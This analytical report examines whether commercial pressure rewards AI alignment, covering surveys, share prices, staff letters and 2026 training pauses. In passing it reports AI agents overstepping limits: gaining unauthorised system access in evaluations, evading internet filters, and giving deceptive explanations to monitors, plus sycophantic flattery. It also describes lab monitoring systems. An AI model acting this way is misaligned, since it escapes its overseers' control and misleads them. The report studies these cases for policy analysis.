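This counts against a strong form of the market claim, in which customers leave a developer soon after an alignment failure. It has little bearing on a weaker form, because in the same quarter OpenAI also cut prices fivefold, in July, and began to release GPT-6 Astra, in September. Suppose the incident cost OpenAI 5% of its business, while lower prices and a better model would otherwise have raised revenue by 40%. Revenue would still have risen by 33%, and the loss would not have been visible in the total.

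Customers who wanted to leave also had no alternative with a clean record. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* notes that Anthropic has said its own technology sometimes got into other companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed several such breaches at the end of July. If customers think all the leading developers have the same problem, an incident may lower their trust in AI agents generally without shifting business between developers. They might then give agents less authority, which would hurt every seller a little. That would give developers a collective reason to improve alignment but only a weak individual one, as with the shared harms in the earlier economic models.

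### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that consumers can push a developer both toward alignment and away from it. In April the company released an update that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's own account, the training had drawn on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the few users who tried the update in advance had seemed to like it. The company released it even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

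Public criticism then led the company to act, which advance testing had not done. The company acted too quickly for cancelled subscriptions to have been the cause, so the pressure was on its reputation more than its sales. The criticism worked because users could post screenshots of the model praising a terrible idea, and anyone who read them understood the fault. Users have no such screenshots to post when an agent quietly exceeds its instructions.

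In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as more capable and less sycophantic. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. The restored model was not the withdrawn update, and users may have missed its warmth, its writing style or its familiarity. It is also unclear from the protests how many customers agreed with them. Still, OpenAI found it worthwhile to sell a model that was worse than GPT-5 by the company's own measures of capability and sycophancy, as one would expect if some people pay for agreeable company rather than good advice.

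### Anthropic's share price on 30 November

Investors have a financial reason to predict how customers will behave, so a share price might show what investors think caution is worth. On 30 November, the day the training delay made headlines, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% early and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. The gain looks like a large reward for slowing down.

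But index funds also had to buy that day, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes after the close. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11% the previous Friday. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) lists several further causes, including favourable ratings from brokers and bargain hunting after the price fell below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold the shares. It also suggests that Amodei's safety proposals and a new security initiative eased some investors' worries about how responsibly the company develops its models.

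MarketBeat's automated news service published two different assessments of the delay on the same day. *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) called it neutral and suggested that the safeguards could support trust. MarketBeat's later report of the closing price listed it as negative news that could postpone progress in a fast-moving market.

The size of the rise is a reason to doubt that the delay caused much of it. CFi.CN reports that Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion when its shares traded at about $115, which implies roughly 17 billion shares. A rise of $14.57 per share therefore added about $250 billion, or about 15 times the company's third-quarter revenue. Investors are unlikely to have valued six more weeks of preparation for one model that highly.

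Economists usually isolate the effect of news on a share by subtracting the return they would have expected without it. They estimate that return from months of earlier trading and compare the remainder with the share's normal daily movements. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before 30 November. They had opened at $111.50, climbed above $115 and fallen below $83, so there was no way to tell what a normal daily movement was. Subtracting the effect of inclusion in the Nasdaq 100 is no easier. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that shares in SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the index.

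At most, the day's trading shows that investors did not rush to sell shares in a company that announced a delay. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) reports that the shares will enter that index on 21 December, so the market's reaction to a safety announcement on or near that date would be just as hard to interpret.

### What would separate trust from capability

A convincing study would need records of individual customers' spending, because company totals reflect so many causes. Platforms such as Vercel, which sell models from several developers, could supply these records. Researchers could look for a disclosure that gave customers new information about a developer's alignment while neither that developer nor its main rivals changed their models or prices. They could then compare customers to whom the information mattered greatly with those to whom it hardly mattered.

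Suppose an independent evaluator reports that one developer's agents often exceed their instructions. Before the report, the developer has a 40% share of spending in two groups: businesses that let agents act without approval, and businesses that use models only to draft text. Three months later, its share is 32% in the first group and 38% in the second. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the 2-point fall in the second group measures everything that affected both, including a general loss of reputation. The other 6 points of the first group's 8-point fall would be the additional effect on customers who rely on an agent's good behaviour.

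The weak point is the assumption that the groups' spending would otherwise have changed alike. A rival's new model might be especially good at agent work, which would produce the same pattern with no change in trust. Researchers would need to check that the groups' spending had followed similar trends beforehand, and repeat the study across several disclosures and developers. Favourable reports would be especially informative, because if bad reports drove customers away but good ones attracted none, developers would have a commercial reason to avoid visible failures but little reason to become safer than their rivals.

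They would also need to know how large the effect is in money. A developer that lost 6 points of market share might win them back with a 10% discount. If that discount cost less than fixing the agents, a company interested only in profit would cut its prices instead.

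## What buyers, the public and AI staff say they want

Several firms have asked businesses why they chose their AI supplier, although most of these firms invest in an AI developer or sell related products to the businesses they surveyed. Pollsters have asked the public how fast AI should advance, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a letter on the same subject.

### Why businesses switch models

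Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups between 30 June and 10 July 2025. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* reports that 11% had switched supplier in the past year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had done neither. According to heise's *Changing of the guard*, 61% gave performance as a reason for switching supplier, 36% gave price, and 22% gave security and compliance.

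The reasons ranked differently in Menlo's 2024 survey. Willison (2024) quotes its figures for why organisations moved to a new model: 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. The figures are too weak to show that buyers lost interest in safety within a year. The 2024 category, "security and safety", covers more than the 2025 category, "security and compliance". If only the firms that had switched answered the 2025 question, about 17 people did and about four of them named security, so the true share could be anywhere between about 10% and 47%.

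Other surveys found much more switching. The Harris Poll questioned 600 chief information officers for a report on decisions they face in 2026. Its sponsor, Dataiku, says 55% had switched supplier at least once, mainly to cut costs. In Vercel's *State of AI*, an undated survey of people who build AI applications, 65% had switched within six months.

| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor's interest | Had switched supplier | Leading reason |
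|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 150 technical decision-makers | Invests in Anthropic | 11% in a year | Performance |
| Dataiku | 600 chief information officers | Sells software for managing several models | 55% at least once | Cost |
| Vercel | Application builders | Sells access to several developers' models | 65% within six months | – |

Each result suits the survey's sponsor. An investor in Anthropic would like Anthropic's customers to look loyal, while Dataiku and Vercel have more to offer a business that expects to switch. The surveys may also count different things as switching. Most large companies use several suppliers at once, so one respondent might count a team trying a new model for one feature, while another might count only a cancelled contract.

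Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed 100 chief information officers for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. By May 2025, security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability in choosing a model. One executive said price mattered much more now that all the models did most tasks well enough. The buyers talked about price and security, although a small difference in alignment should decide a sale when all the models are good enough.

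Some of their other answers also count against the market claim. Companies increasingly used public rankings such as LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to draw up a shortlist. Refusals lose votes there, so a cautious model might miss the shortlist for refusing requests that a business would never make. Agents were also making it harder to leave a supplier, because companies had written pages of instructions for one model and could not be sure that another would follow them the same way. A company might therefore keep an agent whose conduct it disliked.

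The reasons buyers give for switching AI suppliers can understate how much safety matters to them. If a bank rejects any supplier that fails its safety review and then picks the best performer from the rest, it will truthfully say that it chose on performance, even though failing the review would have ruled a supplier out. But this kind of buyer doesn't reward alignment work beyond what a supplier needs to pass.

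### What purchasing departments mean by trust

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, say that large companies' trust in frontier developers has risen substantially. They surveyed a non-random sample of 100 executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies for Andreessen Horowitz. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted by the developer itself, up from about 40% in March 2024. Trust here means being willing to send the company's data to the developer. The executives also said that reasoning models had increased their trust by being more accurate and easier to explain.

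A misaligned model could satisfy all of these requirements. For example, an agent that handles insurance claims could keep every record on approved servers, make the right decision 99% of the time and explain each decision clearly. It might also give itself access to a system that nobody authorised it to use, in order to finish sooner, and the claims department would see only fast, accurate work.

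Explanations are a particularly doubtful test. In November 2026 Axios reported concerns that the most advanced internal models were giving deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. A buyer who insisted on explanations might get convincing but false ones from such a model. Traceability, the ability to follow what a system did, is more useful because complete records could reveal the unauthorised access. Channel Dive reports that 85% of the technology leaders in Dataiku's survey said gaps in traceability and explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects. So companies already want some of what they would need to detect misalignment, whatever their reason.

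Buyers who want trustworthy AI may not pay the model's developer for it. theCUBE Research's *Escaping the AI Reliability Trap* reports that only 46% of business AI leaders have a high level of trust in what language models produce. It argues that trust comes mainly from the systems around a model, such as records of sources, enforced policies and human oversight. The brief promotes Openstream.ai, a company that sells such systems and would benefit from this conclusion. If the conclusion is correct, a business could spend its money on controls and run the cheapest capable model inside them, in which case growing demand for trust would not reward the developer of the best-aligned model.

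Chief executives also seem to have become warier of agents. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job*, based on a 2026 Harris Poll of 900 CEOs, reports that confidence in deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31%. They might fear misconduct, which developers could address by improving alignment, or they might just be disappointed with the results, in which case more capable agents could restore their confidence.

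### What the public says about the pace of AI

Rodriguez (2026) says in an 80,000 Hours podcast that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. People may think this because they fear for their jobs, dislike fake videos or worry that humans will lose control of AI, and each concern needs a different remedy.

Polls that offer a choice of policies are more informative. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership and has no obvious interest in a slowdown. But the question combined safety with data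 security, as procurement surveys often do, so some respondents may have been thinking only of their personal information.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% combines those who want proof first with those who want it never built, so it overstates support for either position alone. The Center for AI Safety reports that the institute also collected over 50,000 signatures for its statement on superintelligence. The signatories chose themselves, so the total doesn't show what share of the public agrees.

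The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. These figures are weak evidence of how fast people want AI to advance, because a worried person might want developers to slow down or might want the United States to develop advanced AI before China does.

In the broadest study of trust in AI, the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm that sells advice on managing AI, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 46% were willing to trust AI systems, with higher trust in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). Yet 66% used AI with some regularity, so at least 20% of respondents used it without being willing to trust it. This weakens the argument that developers lose business when people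 distrust AI.

These 2025 polls predate the Hugging Face attack, and opinion may have hardened since. Gallup mentioned slower development, but no pollster asked respondents whether they would wait two more years for a cancer treatment or accept a higher risk that China would take the lead. Support for caution would probably fall if the question mentioned such a trade-off.

People can also support a slowdown and buy the most capable model without contradicting themselves, because one person's subscription hardly affects how fast the industry moves, while a rule would bind every developer. Strong public support for rules can therefore exist even if buyers ignore safety, and it might even suggest that people don't expect their own purchases to solve the problem.

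### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stresses that it asks for preparation, not for a change of pace now. Some news reports missed this distinction, including one by KEYT, a Californian television station, which described the letter as urging the government to slow AI down.

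The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a figure of 1,324 a few days later, and KEYT reported nearly 1,400 in September. One estimate, which Mowshowitz quotes, divides the signatories at an early stage by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
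|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The 96% of employees who didn't sign the letter did not necessarily disagree with it. Some may not have seen it in time, and LinkedIn's totals include people in sales and administration. Support was stronger among leaders, since the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

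The support of company leaders makes the letter hard to read as a protest by staff against management. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Even so, almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names.

The request was also mild enough for people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks people may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, who wants a ban, complains that the letter plays down the danger, for example by saying only that society "may need" to buy time. Mowshowitz thinks the vague wording was the right choice because it attracted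 more signatures. Because of that wording, the number of signatures does not show how many people want AI development to slow down.

The letter is better evidence about competition. Its signatories say that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they see that pressure in their jobs. Many of them have a financial stake in their employers, so they have little to gain by exaggerating the need for restraint, though rules that bound every company would keep their employers from falling behind rivals. The signatories have no special knowledge of what customers will pay for, and they make no claim about it in the letter.

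A signatory who works on safety at Google DeepMind writes that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Buyers' own tests have the same limit.

### Staff who want training to stop

Some employees want much more than the letter requested. In September, The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported on conversations with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six said some staff were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Nine said employees had met after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do, and many at those meetings agreed that AI was advancing too quickly. Some researchers formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards.

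Axios reported on 24 November that some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the companies could fix the problems with their unreleased models, while others wanted them to stop training new ones. Insiders also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside the companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes a researcher's warning that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which also supports the case for stopping training.

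Nobody knows how common this view is. The two companies had about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn in July, so two dozen people would be about 0.15% of them, even if every source worked there and wanted a halt. Journalists also hear most from people who want to talk. The sources may still be right about the models, since they have information that outsiders lack, but their number doesn't show what most staff think. An anonymous survey of all research staff, with separate questions about halting training, delaying releases and moving people to safety work, would show that within days.

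### A survey question that would test the market claim

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. A 2005 review of 28 studies by James Murphy and three co-authors found that the median stated value was 1.35 times the actual one. If that ratio applied to the $11.20 a month at which Zou's participants valued protection from human review, they would actually pay about $8.30. Survey respondents don't have to spend the money, and a question about privacy or safety draws attention to something a busy buyer would overlook. In a company, the executive who answers the survey may also not be the one who has to pay.

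Businesses sometimes spend more than they predict. The January 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues found that large companies had expected to spend an average of about $3.9 million on AI applications and actually spent nearly $6 million. Those forecasts covered total spending on AI applications, so companies may still overestimate how much extra they would pay for safer AI.

A survey could directly test how much buyers would pay for alignment by asking people who buy AI agents to choose between two that complete the same share of tasks and protect data equally well. It would tell them that an independent evaluator found that one agent exceeds its instructions in 50 of every 10,000 tasks and the other in 5. The survey would vary the price of the better-behaved agent. Nearly everyone should choose it when the prices are equal, so anyone who doesn't is probably not paying attention or doesn't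 believe the evaluator. If half the buyers still chose it at a 10% higher price, the typical buyer would pay about 10% more for alignment.

A random half of the respondents should read that the misconduct harms the buyer's own company, and the other half that it harms outsiders. If the typical premium were 10% in the first group and 1% in the second, developers could charge more for preventing deleted databases but hardly any more for preventing an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

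Researchers could also ask buyers about their last purchase instead of a hypothetical one: "Before you chose your current agent, did you ask how often it exceeds its instructions, and did the answer rule out any supplier?" If most buyers had never asked, alignment could hardly have decided their purchases, even if they rated trust highly elsewhere in the survey.

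## What happened when laboratories delayed or withheld models

Some staff at AI companies wanted training to stop, and several times in 2026 their employers did stop part of it. These decisions are useful evidence about the cost of restraint because delaying a product puts money at risk. But the companies stopped different things. A company loses sales when it withholds a finished model, although its researchers can keep using the model. If it pauses training instead, it can keep selling its current products but may have a weaker one to sell next year.

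The table covers the main cases of 2026. Nearly all the triggers and costs in it come from the companies' own accounts.

| What the company stopped | How long | Trigger | Stated use of the time | Reported cost | What rivals did meanwhile | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | February to June | Skill at exploiting software flaws | Letting selected organisations secure their software | Much of a lead of several months | OpenAI had GPT-5.5 available by June | Partly, from April |
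| OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible hacking ability | Securing research systems; wider monitoring | Significant costs and delays; no sum | Anthropic had an unreleased "Model 2" | No |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | From late September, until it had more safeguards | An agent evaded internet restrictions | Adding safeguards | "A real competitive cost"; no sum | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon | No |
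| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Balancing capability against that behaviour | – | Google released Gemini 4 models; Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 | Only that the model had not appeared |
| Google: general access to Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September | – | – | – | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 | Only that access was limited |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard, not an incident | Security and alignment | A "very substantial" delay; no sum | Google released Gemini 4 Neon; Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro | No |
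| Anthropic: capability research with each new frontier model | 14 days per model | Risk of recursive self-improvement | Studying the new model | – | – | No |

### Claude Mythos and Model 2

In 2019, OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full, according to Tech Trenches. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, he ordered more tests, even though rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to wait painful.

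The delay to Claude Mythos lasted much longer. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. In April the company announced a version called Mythos Preview, said it was too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access to selected organisations. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. The website security company Cloudflare used the model on more than 50 of its code repositories and found it to be much more than a slightly better coding assistant. Even without any progress in alignment, the delay was useful because it gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

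But the restriction failed on its first day. Tech Trenches recounts that an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access to a supplier's systems. The protection a restricted release offers therefore depends on the security of every organisation with access, as well as on whom the developer approves.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Amodei says that by waiting, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Its revenue still grew by 145% in the second quarter, to roughly $11.6 billion, although most customers could not buy a model of this class until the last three weeks. Revenue might have been higher without the delay, but nobody could tell from the published total. If an earlier release would have added 10%, for example, waiting cost Anthropic nearly $1.2 billion, and revenue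 would otherwise have grown by 170%.

A week after Fable's release, Anthropic was dealing with an involuntary shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic models went offline after the government flagged them as dangerous. Anthropic said that the flaws the models had found were minor, and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 could find the same ones without a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that can write secure code. The dispute concerned particular flaws, so it does not contradict Anthropic's earlier claim that Mythos was unusually dangerous. But it shows that withholding a model becomes less useful once rivals sell something similar, because the company that waits loses customers without keeping the capability away from attackers.

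A company that withholds a model from customers forgoes sales, but its development may not slow, because it can still use the model to build the next one. In an August risk report, Anthropic described a stronger system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release externally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. An AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely be first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) if everyone else slowed down and it did not pause internally.

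### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet, then allowed tasks to resume one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

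OpenAI used the time mainly to improve security and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes and expects them to stop the work if they can't rule out an apparent serious breach within another 30. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If those models took up half of a laboratory's computing power, monitoring would use another 10% of the total, and this use would be ongoing, unlike a two-week pause.

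The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports that Pachocki admitted OpenAI already had tools for detecting what a model intended to do, but had not applied them to the evaluation that led to the attack because it underestimated the model. Part of the August pause therefore went to correcting an earlier lapse, which a developer with good security from the start might have avoided. Altman also said that no single event had led to the decision, and that several research observations had shown varying degrees of misalignment as capabilities grew faster than expected.

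It is hard to tell how much all this delayed Astra. OpenAI gave no estimate in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* says the suspended run was to produce Astra. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of that run to 28 August, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September. Six days is very little time to complete its largest ever run and then test the model. Either the run was for a later model or Astra was good enough to sell without it.

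OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the trigger to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had enough additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge. It continued its sales effort, and on 22 September it unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

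GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of misalignment keeping a product from customers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, added that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This case fits the market claim fairly well, because business customers would also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may have shelved the model partly because it expected complaints. If so, commercial pressure can favour restraint when customers would notice the fault.

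Other developers have said less about holding models back. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so it did not leave the market to its rivals, whatever it lost by restricting Argon. In September, Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of its Muse model as proof that companies can restrain themselves, but the evidence for that delay is his own account.

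### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining received the most attention, partly because Amodei presented it as an example for other companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

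The most tangible change was in staffing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. One hundred people is just under 2% of the 5,567 employees LinkedIn listed in the summer, but probably a much larger share of those able to train a frontier model. If the reassigned employees stay in their new jobs after January, the move could reduce capability work more than the six-week delay does.

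Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. It says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. On alignment, it is improving its training tasks and data and, before adopting important new algorithms, assessing whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor. Most of these measures protect against theft or intrusion, so they should reassure people who fear that a foreign government will steal a model more than people who mainly fear that a model will deceive its developer.

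Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale internal research has continued and will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better algorithms, which the delayed model will then use from the start. This helps explain why Lifland estimated the effect on dangerous capabilities at only two or three days. Amodei calls the delay very substantial by comparing six weeks with the lead American developers have over one another, which is rarely more than a few months. That comparison would be fair if all of Anthropic's progress had stopped for six weeks, but only one stage of it did.

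Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay, though Anthropic had several incidents that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Freedom Bunker reports that the institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. During August it halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. These incidents could naturally have led Anthropic to set a higher standard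 in the autumn, which is consistent with Amodei's statement if he means that nothing new had gone wrong.

The same essay announced that Anthropic had held back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's remark that holding models back from internal and commercial use had caused "costly delays", but again he gives no figure. Customers already had a recent product, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. It released the stronger Mythos 5.2 the same day, but only to vetted organisations.

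### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research intended to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei regards the rule as a small first step towards the legal speed limit he wants for all developers.

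The rule could have a larger effect than the postponed pretraining. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He also values it as practice for longer waits. These estimates assume that Anthropic would keep the rule when it has the most reason to break it, with a rival close behind and a new model that could greatly speed up its own research.

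It would be difficult to show that Anthropic had kept its 14-day commitment. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone draws the line between capability work and safety work, and that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks what happens during the 14 days or publishes a record of who used the model. The two kinds of work also overlap. If researchers use a new model to find and remove training tasks that reward cheating, the next model will probably be better aligned, and it will also complete more of its tasks properly. Researchers could honestly call this safety work even if they mainly wanted a better product.

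### Who can confirm a delay

Only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start pretraining, and Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company will see training begin. One X user accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then calling the delay moral restraint. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway.

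Anthropic's prospectus makes it harder to believe the first of these suspicions, that the company failed to start on time and then invented a reason. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. It therefore told investors about the delay before November, although managers might have known in October that the model would be late. Even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed, because a false prospectus carries legal risk.

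But the filing weakens the claim that the delay was a new act of leadership. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk five weeks before the essay presented it to the public as an example to the industry. The essay also adds alignment as a reason for the delay, while the prospectus passage that Tech Trenches quotes concerns theft of the weights. Anthropic may have extended the delay to do more alignment work, or it may have described the same decision more attractively to a different audience.

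The prospectus does not resolve Archimedes's point. Developers must divide a limited supply of chips among pretraining, later training, experiments and customers. If Anthropic would have used its chips for something else until January anyway, it gave up nothing during the six weeks. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if the company used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would expose it. That offers some protection against an outright lie, but little against a generous description of a schedule that was always uncertain, because few employees would risk their jobs to dispute the meaning of "planned".

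An outside evaluator could check a delay properly if the developer submitted its training schedule in advance. Suppose a company tells the evaluator in September that it will start training on 1 November, and later announces a delay to 15 December. The evaluator can confirm both dates. To judge whether the November date was realistic, the evaluator would also need to see whether the chips, data and software were ready by then, and what the chips were used for instead. If the software wasn't ready until 10 December, only the last five days of the six-week delay were voluntary.

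Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so somebody outside theline of command may soon be able to confirm whether a delay was real. METR's staff had already worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, the last few weeks before pretraining would have begun. But when METR reported on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public would need at least a plain statement from an evaluator that a delay was real, even if the supporting records stayed secret.

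### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also changed their written rules about when they would stop. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

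Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every frontier developer, so a company that stopped alone might fall behind without making anyone safer. PC Gamer quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the reasoning of the race models, and it can be correct. But Anthropic presumably understood that it had competitors when it made the promise, which was valuable because it would hold even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

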